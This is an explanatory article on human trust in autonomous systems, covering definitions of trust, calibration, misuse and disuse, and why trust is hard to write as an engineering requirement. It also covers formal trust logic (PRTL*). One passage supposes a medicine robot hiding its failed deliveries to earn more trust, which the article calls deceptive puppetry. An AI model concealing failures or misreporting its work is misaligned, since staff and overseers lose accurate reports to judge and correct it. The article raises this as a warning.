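# Human trust in autonomous systems: why it is hard to specify, and what harm follows when it is misunderstood

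## What does it mean to trust a machine?

Engineers and psychologists both study human trust in autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that act with little or no human supervision, such as delivery robots, partly self-driving cars and software agents. People who work beside such a system have to keep judging how much to leave to it. Much of the early research concerned aircraft autopilots and industrial process control. The literature is now large, and *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) covers 1,156 empirical studies. Well over half of them came from technology-focused fields such as robotics and computer science, and fewer than a fifth came from psychology and the social sciences, even though trust is a person's state of mind.

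Some of the confusion in this literature comes from its vocabulary. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) examines 172 papers that discuss trust alongside principles of AI ethics, and finds that writers often fail to separate the trust people place in a system from the system's trustworthiness. A small example can distinguish these two ideas from each other and from two others that are often confused with them.

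### The worker and the medicine robot

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital worker who counts and sorts medicines while a robot takes them to patients' rooms in batches. Some batches go to a single room and others to several. For each batch, the worker can send the robot off by itself and go on counting, or steer it by remote control.

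Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) point out in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* that a robot that travels independently can still need staff to load it, confirm receipt, sort out access problems and recover it when a mission fails. The worker who presses "send" therefore depends on both the robot and the staff at its destination.

The robot's trustworthiness is how much it deserves to be trusted with a given task in given conditions. It depends on things like the cameras, the battery, the software and the layout of the building, but not on the worker's opinion of the robot. The same robot may deserve a good deal of trust for a trip to one room on the same floor and very little for a round of six rooms that involves a lift.

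That opinion is the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) stress in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* that it varies with the person, the task and the moment. One worker may judge the robot by its past deliveries and another by its certification label, so they can reach different conclusions about the same robot.

Trust is the attitude that grows out of such beliefs. A worker who trusts the robot feels that it will help get the medicines to the patients, even though it might fail and failure would have consequences. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, take this distinction between belief and attitude from a standard framework in social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. An attitude includes feeling, so two workers could agree on the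 robot's chance of success and still differ in how comfortable they are handing it a tray of insulin.

Reliance is what the worker does, and it comes in degrees. A worker who sends the robot but watches its camera the whole way relies on it much less than one who goes back to the counting. Reliance can also differ from trust. A worker who trusts the robot may still steer it by hand because the drugs are dangerous, or because setting up an autonomous run takes more effort than it saves. Another may send it without trusting it because a queue is building up and every colleague does the same. Schlicker and colleagues name time pressure and social conformity as reasons why behaviour can look like trust when it isn't.

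Engineers can work on the robot's trustworthiness directly, but they can influence the worker's trust only through what the worker sees, hears and is inclined to believe. People sometimes judge a system trustworthy when it is not. Trust "is not an innate trait of the system", according to a 2017 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, a US defence research centre, quoted in *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021).

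### Two definitions

The field's best-known definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), written with managers and employees in mind, defines trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person who trusts expects the other party to do a particular thing that matters to the truster, and is willing to depend on it whether or not they can monitor or control that party.

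Vulnerability means that the person has something to lose. A worker who sends the robot out with empty trays to test it in a new corridor hardly needs to trust it. The "particular thing" is the task the person trusts the robot to do. Mayer and colleagues hold that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?"

Their definition also excludes predictability and cooperation, which people commonly take for trust. An employee whose boss punishes anyone who brings bad news can predict the boss's reaction, and so says nothing. People will also cooperate with a colleague they distrust if a powerful manager would punish betrayal. Taking a risk does not always involve trust either. A farmer who plants a crop gambles on rain but, on this account, does not trust the weather, because the weather is not a party to any relationship.

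The farmer's case shows why the definition is hard to apply to machines. Mayer and colleagues limit it to trust in an identifiable party whom the trusting person sees as acting by its own will. A medicine robot falls somewhere between a colleague and the weather. It is identifiable enough, but the definition covers it only to the extent that the worker credits it with something like a will.

Lee and See dropped that condition. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a piece of automation that acts on the individual's behalf. They also redefined trust from an intention to the attitude that precedes it, because workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation also shape what people intend and do. Anyone who calls the intention or the act "trust"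 will confuse the effects of trust with the effects of these other factors.

Lee and See's shorter definition also has gaps. It omits monitoring and control, which Mayer and colleagues thought important enough to mention, and refers to goals in general where the older definition refers to a particular action. Neither definition covers whether the trust is deserved, so a worker devoted to a hopeless robot trusts it fully under both. Lee and See acknowledge this and treat the appropriateness of trust as a separate question that must be considered alongside the basic definition.

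The two accounts differ less than their wording suggests, since both require vulnerability and both distinguish trust from the act of relying. According to Mayer and colleagues, people take the risk of relying when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. So a worker whose trust in the robot stays the same might send it out alone with vitamins but steer it by hand when it carries morphine.

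The Lee and See definition is easier to apply to machines because it does not depend on what the worker thinks about the robot's will. It is also cited more often. Of the studies in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, 25.9% cite Lee and See and 14.5% cite Mayer and colleagues, whose paper was not cited much in this field before 2012.

### Grounds for trust

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed reasons for trusting a particular colleague to three: the colleague's ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See matched each reason to a kind of information that a person could have about a machine.

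| Ground for trusting a person | Counterpart in a machine | What the worker might ask about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill and competence in a specific domain | Performance: what the machine does, and how reliably | Does it reach the right rooms with the whole batch? |
| Integrity: keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts | Process: how the machine works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | How does it choose a route, and what happens if nobody answers the door? |
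| Benevolence: wanting to do good to the trusting person, beyond self-interest | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether the present use is one they intended | Did they build it for medicines, or for laundry? |

In people, ability, benevolence and integrity vary independently. A mentor may be brilliant and honest but have no particular attachment to the junior colleague who needs protecting, and a kind mentor without ability can do real damage. How much evidence a person needs before trusting someone also depends on their propensity to trust, a fairly stable trait that matters most when they know little about the other party.

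Performance applies easily to robots, and process more or less does too. Benevolence is harder to apply because, as Duenser and Douglas observe, moral considerations do not influence what a machine does. Some writers conclude that people can only rely on machines and never trust them. Lee and See address the problem with "purpose", which attributes the goodwill to the designers. A worker then judges whether the people who built the robot meant it for this kind of job and considered the interests of staff and patients. People's attitudes to the maker and to the machine can still differ. Duenser and Douglas note that people use technology from companies they distrust, sometimes because their job leaves them no choice.

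According to Lee and See, trust tends to be fragile when it rests on a single ground and to hold up better when it rests on several. A worker who knows only that the robot has arrived every time so far has no other reason to trust it when it fails to arrive. A colleague who also understands how it plans its route can consider whether the failure has any bearing on the next trip.

### Calibration, overtrust and undertrust

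Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with the machine's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Trust matches capability on the diagonal. Points above the line are overtrust, and points below it are undertrust, which they call distrust. If we use expected success as a rough stand-in for trust, and the robot completes 80 of every 100 rounds, then a worker who expects 99 overtrusts it and one who expects 50 undertrusts it.

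A worker who trusts a poor robot very little can therefore be well calibrated. Calibration can also be lost without any change in the worker. If a software update makes the robot worse at lifts, trust that was well calibrated before the update becomes overtrust.

Trust that matches a machine's overall reliability can still be wrong for particular tasks. Suppose the robot rarely fails on single-room trips but often fails on longer rounds. A worker who has the same moderate trust in it for both may be right on average, but trusts it too little on the short trips and too much on the long ones. Lee and See call the missing quality specificity, meaning that trust should depend on the particular function and change with conditions, such as when visitors fill the corridors. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better machines from worse ones.

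Schlicker and colleagues complain that researchers define and measure calibration in too many different ways, and turn to an earlier step, where the worker forms an impression of the robot from cues. The accuracy of that impression depends partly on the system, which has to provide cues relevant to its real quality. A green battery light is easy to see but doesn't show how well the robot navigates. Accuracy also depends on the person, who has to notice the cue and use it properly. A dirty camera lens is a relevant cue, but it helps only a worker who looks at the lens and knows how dirt affects the robot's vision. Miscalibrated trust may therefore be as much the fault of the display as of the person reading it.

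### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Overtrust and undertrust describe attitudes. The usual terms for what people do with automation come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions. The term does not imply malice. The worker who sends the robot on a round it cannot manage, and does not check, is misusing it in this sense. Disuse is neglect or underuse, as when the worker steers every delivery by hand although the robot would do it well.

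Overtrust often leads to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but how much people trust a machine doesn't always determine how they use it. A worker with no time to check a robot may misuse it without overtrusting it.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose one delivery in 1,000 has a real fault, and the robot's alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off on 2% of deliveries without a fault. Over 1,000 deliveries, the alarm will go off about 20 times when nothing is wrong and about once for a real fault. A worker who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will probably also ignore it when the fault is real.

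The last of Parasuraman and Riley's categories is abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function "without due regard for the consequences for human performance", so that the operator's job becomes whatever the machine does not do. In the hospital, a manager might buy robots, cut the number of porters and make the person who counts medicines responsible for every delivery as well. Siwek and Świetlicka report that earlier models of hospital robots rarely put loading, receiving and recovery work on the schedules of the staff whose time the robots should free, a planning omission that invites such abuse.

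Abuse can in turn produce both misuse and disuse. The overloaded worker may stop checking the robot, or may give up on it altogether. Ordering people to use a machine does not guarantee that they will. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Lewis, Sycara and Walker, 2018) reports that operators who distrust a device that company policy or regulation forces on them have been known to "creatively disable" it. Either outcome could look like a personal failing if we consider only the operator, but it results from a decision that someone else made before the robot's first trip.

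### Automation and autonomy

Lee and See wrote about automation, which they defined broadly enough to include almost any technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls a process. Lewis and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for systems that carry out the specific actions their designers programmed. They call a system autonomous if it can respond to situations that its designers did not program or foresee. The difference is one of degree. A hospital cart that follows a fixed track and halts at any obstacle is automated, while a robot that finds its own way round a blocked corridor has at least some autonomy.

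People often trust a device because they know what it will do, even if they have no idea why. According to Danks (2017), in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, they trust other people because they understand roughly why those people act, so they can tolerate surprises. Autonomy weakens trust based on prediction, because one reason to use an autonomous system is that it may find a good course of action nobody expected. Danks's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which won a game against the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that no human would have played.

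A machine's reasons are also hard to understand. People infer one another's reasons by assuming that others think much as they do, but this assumption misleads them about machines. When a ball rolls into the road, a human driver slows down in case a child follows. A self-driving car might detect only an obstacle and swerve around it at full speed. Danks concludes that passengers cannot build interpersonal trust just by watching the car drive, because they will misunderstand its reasons. Similarly, if the robot pauses outside a patient's door, the hospital worker may think it is being courteous when it may have lost its network connection.

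A worker who cannot predict an autonomous robot's route may still trust it because the medicines nearly always arrive on time, and a good record is a good reason for trust. But that record is evidence for conditions like those in which the robot earned it, and people want autonomy largely for conditions that nobody planned for. The research is limited in a similar way, since much of what Konaev and colleagues surveyed in 2021 dealt with automated and traditional expert systems, and notably less with autonomous ones.

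## Why is trust hard to write as an engineering requirement?

Suppose a hospital wants to order twenty medicine robots. The contract will include a specification, which states what the robots must and must not do, precisely enough for engineers to build and test against. The hospital might well want to add "operators shall trust the robot", because robots that staff refuse to use are a waste of money. This would be a poor requirement, which is easiest to see by comparing it with a good one.

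### What a specification needs

A good requirement might read: "The robot shall never travel faster than 0.5 metres per second while a person is within two metres of it." Speed and distance are observable, so two inspectors with the same instruments will get the same readings. The test has a clear result, since a single reading of 0.6 metres per second beside a person is a failure. The result also applies to other robots of the same model because they share a design and software, so engineers can test a few thoroughly and give the rest a routine check.

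Engineers also have to state their assumptions, including some that seem too obvious to mention. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. If an engineer enters only this requirement into a program that builds robot controllers automatically, the program will report that no controller can meet it, because a wall could move and hit the robot. Adding the assumption that walls stay still changes the result.

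Many requirements are either safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, or liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with an aircraft's control system. The safety property is that the system must never be in take-off and landing modes at the same time, and the liveness property is that the aircraft must eventually reach cruising altitude. A robot that delivers medicine needs both types, because it could avoid ever hitting anyone by never leaving its charging dock. A single recorded violation proves that a safety property has failed. Liveness is harder to disprove, since a late robot might still arrive, so in practice engineers usually add a deadline.

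Engineers can check such properties by exploring every possible behaviour of a model of the system, monitoring the real system as it runs, or testing it in simulation. Kress-Gazit and colleagues stress that all three methods need a specification first, and that any guarantee holds only relative to that specification and its assumptions.

We could phrase "operators shall trust the robot" to look like a safety property, such as "operators' trust never falls below an agreed level", or a liveness property, such as "every operator eventually comes to trust the robot". The difficulty in both versions lies with trust as a quantity.

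### "Operators shall trust the robot"

Trust is in the operator, so engineers could run a robot on a test track for a year without learning whether it meets a trust requirement. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, objects to the popular phrase "building in trust" for this reason. A maker can build durability into a garment or accuracy into a watch, but can't build in trust, because it depends on people other than the maker.

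Trust also depends on who is being asked to trust the system. Tate lists those whose trust a self-driving car would need, including passengers, other road users, insurers and several levels of government, and argues that the same evidence will not persuade them all. The requirement names only the operators and leaves out what they should trust the robot to do. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) similarly argues that trust in programs that write and change software depends on who is relying on the program, under what conditions, and the consequences of a failure.

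An engineer could try to estimate trust indirectly. According to *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), this requires a model of how trust changes over time, fitted to measurements taken from people as they interact with the system. The number the engineer tests would therefore also depend on assumptions about people.

People differ in how safe they feel around a robot. In *Integrating Perceptions*, Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025) ran a simulated medical evacuation with 61 volunteers. Thirty-one played casualties and rode on a robot, 30 stood by its route as bystanders, and all of them rated how safe they felt. The researchers started with a safety score between 0 and 1, based on the robot's distance and speed, then fitted an exponent, ρ, for each person to make the score match that person's ratings. A higher ρ means the person needs more room to feel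 safe.

The average ρ among bystanders was 0.97 and the highest was 2.87. At a distance where the unadjusted score is 0.5, the average bystander's score would be about 0.51 and the most cautious bystander's about 0.14 for the same robot behavior. Most of the volunteers fell into a few clusters, so a manufacturer might manage with a handful of settings. But they were students at one university with an average age of 20, and patients on a geriatric ward could fall into quite different clusters. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that one model can reasonably represent every robot of a type, but there is no model of a "typical" human.

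A person's answer also depends on what happened before. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, asked 32 people to walk down a corridor while a humanoid robot passed them at distances from 50 to 130 centimetres. Average comfort was 6.19 out of 7 when each pass was farther away than the last, and 5.64 when each was closer, although the distances were the same. The researchers suspect that people compared each pass with the one before. The study measured comfort rather than trust, but the order of trials could easily affect trust ratings too.

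Kress-Gazit and colleagues observe that as people get used to a machine over time, they become less cautious with it and begin to cut corners. A robot could therefore pass a trust test and fail the same test months later without any change to its hardware or software. Abeywickrama and colleagues add that a change in people's trust may force engineers to rewrite a robot's specified behaviour even when it is safe.

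The most serious problem with requiring trust is that a manufacturer could meet the requirement without improving the robot. In *Autonomous Agents and Human Interpersonal Trust*, Atkinson and Clark (2013) set out to derive engineering requirements from what social scientists know about trust between people. They spoke to people involved with Robonaut, a humanoid robot built to assist astronauts. The astronauts said that safety and predictability mattered most to them. The developers said that dressing the robot in a spacesuit finally turned the astronauts' distrust into trust. This is only an anecdote from informal interviews, but it suggests that if a contract had required astronauts to trust the robot, the manufacturer could have fulfilled it by changing the robot's clothing.

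The spacesuit harmed nobody, but Atkinson and Clark are more worried about machines that send social signals unconnected to their real internal state, which they call "dangerous and deceptive puppetry". A medicine robot that hid its failed deliveries from the staff would probably score better on trust than one that reported them. Trust can also rise without deception. Tate recalls that when American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Their presence was irrelevant to regulators, but it might well have reassured the public.

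Software engineers sometimes set a similar goal. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (De Sanctis, Inverardi and Pelliccione, 2024) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, but still calls for engineering that increases people's confidence in digital systems and makes those systems easier to accept. It adds that people should clearly understand what the systems can do. Without that condition, engineers could meet the goal through the puppetry that Atkinson and Clark warn about.

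The requirement could instead read "operators shall trust the robot as far as it deserves". This wording removes the reward for deception and rules out overtrust, but engineers would have to measure both the operators' trust and the robot's trustworthiness, task by task and on comparable scales. Trust would also still vary between people and over time.

### Safe, and perceived as safe

Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that people will trust a robot to act safely only if it does so obviously and demonstrably. The robot must therefore be perceived as safe as well as be safe, which may take "a considerable safety margin". Their paper is a research agenda and does not test this claim, but the corridor experiment offers some support. Even the closest pass, with the centres of the robot and the walker 50 centimetres apart, should have involved no contact, yet average comfort was 4.12 out of 7 at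 that distance, compared with 6.65 at 110 centimetres.

An invented example shows how the two requirements can differ. A nurse is reading a noticeboard at the end of a corridor, and the medicine robot is coming straight towards the nurse at one metre per second. How close can it get before it must start braking?

Engineers who work with robot arms have a standard way to calculate this. They use the protective separation distance, which *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm* defines as the minimum distance that ensures the robot can stop before a collision. In the notation of *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, it is

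$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here S_h is how far the person moves before the robot stops, S_r is how far the robot travels before it reacts, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for a person's reach, and the two Z terms allow for errors in sensing where the person and the robot are. Safety standards require engineers to use validated worst-case reaction times, so an inspector can check each term.

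| Term | Nurse stands still | Nurse walks towards the robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's movement during the 0.7 seconds the robot takes to react and stop | 0 m | 1.40 m |
| Robot's travel during a reaction time of 0.2 seconds | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Robot's braking distance at 2 m/s² | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Reach and sensing errors | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Safe distance to begin braking | 0.55 m | 1.95 m |

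If a nurse stands still, a robot that begins to brake 55 centimetres away from her will stop in time and pass its safety test. But she sees a loaded robot cabinet approaching at walking pace until it is less than an arm's length away, and she jumps aside. If she would feel safe only if the robot began to slow down at 1.5 metres, the manufacturer would have to make it start slowing 95 centimetres earlier, even though this isn't needed to prevent a collision.

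That extra distance can delay the robot. In a narrow, busy corridor, a robot that slows down for everyone within 1.5 metres will often be late. If it also has to satisfy a colleague who wants three metres, it may never get through, which would violate its liveness requirement. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe the same problem for a self-driving car joining a motorway, where the safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is near, which could take a very long time on a busy road. Abeywickrama and colleagues, who write that "Optimal safety does not imply optimal trust", imagine a car in a crowded market square that would get through sooner by creeping forward than by waiting for a completely clear path.

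The only assumption that changes in the second column of the table is that the nurse can walk towards the robot at two metres per second, the top speed that *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* assumes for people working beside a robot arm. The safe distance rises to 1.95 metres, so the 1.5 metres that made the nurse feel safe is now too short. Because people can misjudge whether they are safe in either direction, engineers need to work out both the safe distance and the distance at which people feel safe. A distance shorter than the safe one is unacceptable, even if people are comfortable with it.

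Kress-Gazit and colleagues also consider a robot's trust in a person. When the two share control, as with a powered wheelchair or a rehabilitation robot, the robot's software needs to estimate how far to rely on the person so that it can take over when necessary. "Trust" means something different here, since the software has no attitude towards anyone. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest measuring the person's ability to do the task and their current state, such as how tired they are.

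A system's trust in its operator is in some ways easier to specify than the operator's trust in the system, because engineers can choose the signals and the threshold. Driver-assistance systems already do a simple version of this by tracking where the driver is looking and suggesting a break if the driver is staring or hardly moving their eyes. But a rehabilitation robot that steps in too readily deprives the patient of the exercise the therapy is meant to provide, so this requirement needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that trust in both directions needs richer specification languages than those used for safety and liveness, and logicians have proposed some in which "trusts" is a formal term.

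### Ten open challenges

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* grew out of a workshop that a British research programme, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, held in September 2021. The programme had six areas, namely resilience, trust, functionality, verifiability, security, and governance and regulation. A speaker from each area identified one challenge, and the group added one that was common to the whole programme and three about how systems and their specifications evolve. The ten challenges are how to specify or provide:

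1. human behaviour, so that people and machines can cooperate
2. human factors, and systems that adapt to data about their users
3. standards and assurance for systems whose functions change
4. systems that engineers can verify
5. security from a social perspective
6. the real intent behind requirements in governance
7. explainability
8. specifications that evolve
9. specifications that are incomplete
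10. competing demands and the behaviour of others

The list records the judgement of one country's researchers, and they deliberately left the question of how to formalise any of it for later.

The first challenge is difficult partly because theories of human behaviour differ on what engineers would need to specify. A behaviourist treats each action as a response to a stimulus, which would suit a specification, but Abeywickrama and colleagues find this too narrow. In an approach based on joint action, people also act on their understanding of what the machine is doing. In the social identity approach, people behave differently depending on which group they feel part of at the time, so strangers in an emergency may start helping one another once they see themselves as one group. To use this theory, engineers would have to represent a psychological state in software.

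Several of the same researchers later tried to do so. Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues (2026), in *FormIDEAble*, simulate an evacuation in which a robot finds someone who has fallen. It can ask a nearby survivor to help or call a professional rescuer, of whom there are few. The survivor's sense of shared identity is invisible to the robot, so its software estimates a probability from outward cues. It then looks for the strategy with the lowest expected cost among those that satisfy

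$$P(\text{help arrives within the time limit}) \ge p$$

where p is a threshold that the engineers choose. When the model predicted that the robot would meet the time limit, it was right at least 93% of the time.

This requirement concerns only whether help arrives. The survivor's state of mind enters through the assumptions as an estimated probability, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate. The researchers trained the predictor on 100 runs of the simulator they also used to test it, and they acknowledge that real people in emergencies may behave differently.

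The second challenge comes from the programme's trust area. A robot that helps someone to dress or to steer a wheelchair has to decide when and how to help, so its software needs a model of that person's skills, beliefs and intentions, which it must infer from sparse and noisy sensor readings. The person may also change, whether suddenly, gradually or in a recurring pattern. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a disabled child with a powered mobility device, who will need different help as they grow and learn. A specification that fixed the amount of help at the start would soon be wrong.

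States of mind come up in other challenges too. For security, Abeywickrama and colleagues want specifications to capture the public's beliefs, desires and fears, and even misinformation. In the challenge of competing demands, a car may have to follow unwritten social norms. Even written rules can depend on what other people will do. The UK Highway Code tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down, so an engineer must decide how the other driver might react before turning this rule into a test.

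### The comparison with usability

One objection is that these arguments would also rule out usability requirements, which engineers routinely write. How easy a machine is to use also depends on people, who differ and who improve with practice. Engineers handle this by naming the users, the task and the conditions, and then running a trial. For the medicine robot, an invented requirement might be that at least 18 of 20 trained nurses shall send a delivery within one minute without help. The robot can still meet this requirement if one nurse is slow, because it applies to the group.

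The objection shows that a requirement can concern people's feelings. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of how robots move among people, lists "perceived safety" as a requirement and breaks it down into respecting personal space, moving naturally and not startling anyone. Neggers and colleagues turn comfort into a distance. If the pass mark is a comfort rating of 6 out of 7, their results give 80 centimetres between the centres of the robot and the walker. They admit that the 6 is arbitrary and that elderly people may want more room. But the 18 out of 20 in the usability requirement is arbitrary too, so arbitrary thresholds are not a problem specific to trust.

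When a nurse sends a delivery by robot in 40 seconds, the trial has directly shown that the controls work, but a high trust score could be good or bad, depending on how well the robot performs. A trial of trust therefore has to include robot failures. If the robot fails once in every 1,000 deliveries, and 20 nurses make ten deliveries each, there is only about an 18% chance that anyone will see a failure. Experimenters can stage failures, but then the nurses' trust will reflect the staged failure rate instead of the real one.

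Trial results may also not hold in ordinary work. Tate cites older systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in practice. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are being studied. That could affect a usability trial too, but it is a bigger problem in a trial of trust, because nurses working with dummy pills risk nothing.

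User trials measure what people do with a robot better than how much they trust it. Tate defines a trustworthy system partly as one that its intended users will dependably use correctly. Observers can check correct use much as they check usability, so it is one thing engineers can specify instead of trust. A self-driving car that leaves its driver idle for hours and then suddenly needs them to take over would fail this test, however much the driver trusted it.

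## Can human trust be captured in a formal logic?

Engineers can specify that people use a robot correctly without mentioning trust. Some logicians have addressed trust directly by making "trusts" a term in a formal language, so that software can check a statement about trust much as it checks one about speed. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) is the fullest attempt. Its logic, PRTL* (Probabilistic Rational Temporal Logic), defines trust in terms of probabilities, beliefs and intentions.

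### Checking a model against a formula

In model checking, a program works out whether a model of a system satisfies a formula that expresses a requirement. The model lists the states the system can be in and the moves between them. In a temporal logic, formulas can refer to time, with symbols such as ◇ for "eventually" and □ for "always". In a probabilistic temporal logic, they can also refer to how likely something is.

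Suppose the medicine robot completes 90% of its trips unaided, and staff rescue it on half of the others. The formula

$$P^{\ge 0.95}\,\Diamond\, delivered$$

means that the robot will eventually deliver the batch with a probability of at least 0.95. It is true in this model, because 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If we raised the figure to 0.99, it would be false.

PRTL* extends an existing logic of this kind. Its models are stochastic multiplayer games, in which the players, called agents, can be people or machines. In each state, every agent chooses an action, and their combined choices determine the probability of each possible next state. The randomness can represent a failed component or a blocked corridor.

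Huang and colleagues then give each agent goals and an intention. Goals are general attitudes, such as a willingness to take risks. An intention is a plan the agent has committed to, and an agent has only one at a time. Each intention comes with a rule for choosing actions, so anyone who knew an agent's intention could predict its behaviour, at least as a probability. An agent can therefore make two kinds of move in the game, acting or changing its mind.

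### Alice, Bob and 40 dollars

The paper's main example is a game in which Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice withholds her money, both keep what they have. If she invests it with Bob, he can turn the combined 15 dollars into 40. He then either shares the money, so that each has 20, or keeps it all and leaves Alice with nothing.

Purely selfish players would never make the investment. Bob would rather have 40 dollars than 20, and Alice can see that, so she withholds. Experiments have not confirmed this prediction, and one possible reason is that people care about being trusted. Huang and colleagues allow for this by giving the players goals:

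- Alice is either "active", in which case she invests with a probability of 0.9, or "passive", in which case she invests with a probability of 0.3.
- Bob is either an "opportunist", who always keeps the money, or an "investor", who wants a good relationship with Alice. An investor shares if he believes, with a probability above 0.7, that Alice is active.

Neither player can see the other's goals or intentions, so each starts with a "preference function" that assigns probabilities to them. Despite its name, the function describes what a player expects, not what the player wants. Bob thinks Alice is active with probability 2/3. Alice knows nothing about Bob, so she gives "investor" and "opportunist" a probability of 1/2 each. She thinks an investor would share with probability 3/4 and an opportunist would never share.

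The players update these expectations by Bayes' rule as they watch each other act. If Alice invests, Bob's belief that she is active becomes

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.9}{\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.9+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.3}=\frac{6}{7}\approx 0.86$$

Bob's starting belief of 2/3 was just below the threshold of 0.7. Alice's investment raises it above the threshold, so if Bob is an investor, he will now share.

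The belief operator in PRTL* uses averages of this kind. To find how strongly Alice believes that Bob will share, we average the probability of sharing over every history of the game that fits what she has seen, weighting each history by how likely she thinks it is. After investing, she cannot tell whether Bob is an investor or an opportunist, so her belief that he will share is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 3/8.

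### Competence, disposition and dependence

Huang and colleagues base their account of trust on a theory that Falcone and Castelfranchi published in 2001. In this theory, trusting someone's competence means believing they can do something, and trusting their disposition means believing they are willing to do it. PRTL* represents this difference with two sets of intentions. An agent's legal intentions are those it could adopt, and its possible intentions are those it might actually adopt, given its goals and beliefs.

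If ψ is the task, h is a history that the trusting agent cannot rule out, b(h) is the probability it gives to that history, and x is an intention of the other agent, then

$$\text{competence trust}=\sum_h b(h)\,\max_{x\ \text{legal}}\Pr(\psi\mid h,x)$$

$$\text{disposition trust}=\sum_h b(h)\,\min_{x\ \text{possible}}\Pr(\psi\mid h,x)$$

Competence trust assumes that the other agent does the best it could, and disposition trust assumes that it does the worst it might really do. These versions apply when the question is whether trust is at least a certain amount.

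Alice's trust in Bob's competence to share is 1, because he could hand over the money whether he is an investor or an opportunist. Her trust in his disposition to share is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, because an investor will share and an opportunist won't.

Dependence can be strong or weak. Alice depends strongly on Bob for a result if his choice of intention determines whether that result is likely enough. She depends weakly on him if she expects his likely choices to bring a better result than anything she could do herself. For example, a hospital worker depends weakly on the robot if she could carry the medicine upstairs herself but would probably arrive later.

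With these operators, an engineer could write a requirement that operators come to trust a robot:

$$\forall\Diamond\;\mathbb{DT}^{\ge 0.8}_{worker,\,robot}\;\Diamond\,delivered$$

In words, however events turn out, the worker will at some point have a trust of at least 0.8 in the robot's disposition to deliver the batch eventually. This is far more precise than "operators shall trust the robot" because it specifies the person, the task and the degree of trust. Formulas can also contain other formulas. For example, a formula can express Bob's belief about how much Alice trusts him, and a designer could use it as a condition for Bob's decision to share.

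The definition of disposition trust awkwardly makes Alice's trust depend on Bob's actual decision rule, which she can't see. She trusts his disposition to a degree of 1/2, but believes he will share with a probability of only 3/8, because that belief uses her own estimate that an investor shares three times out of four. If Bob's threshold were 0.9 instead of 0.7, her investment would no longer persuade him, and even an investor would keep the money. Her disposition trust would then fall from 1/2 to 0, although she had learned nothing new.

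The operator thus mixes Alice's perception of Bob's trustworthiness with his actual trustworthiness. Huang and colleagues concede that using Alice's own expectations might be more natural. In this game that would make her disposition trust 3/8, the same as her belief. They kept the simpler definition partly because the alternative would require expectations about other people's expectations.

### Why no program can check every formula

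The general checking problem for PRTL* is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every model and every formula. This is because an agent's beliefs depend on everything it has observed. A game with only a few states can go on for ever, so there is no limit to the number of histories, and each may leave the agent with a slightly different belief. A program looking for a moment when trust reaches 0.8 can stop if it finds one, but if it has found none after a million steps, it may have no way to tell whether one lies ahead.

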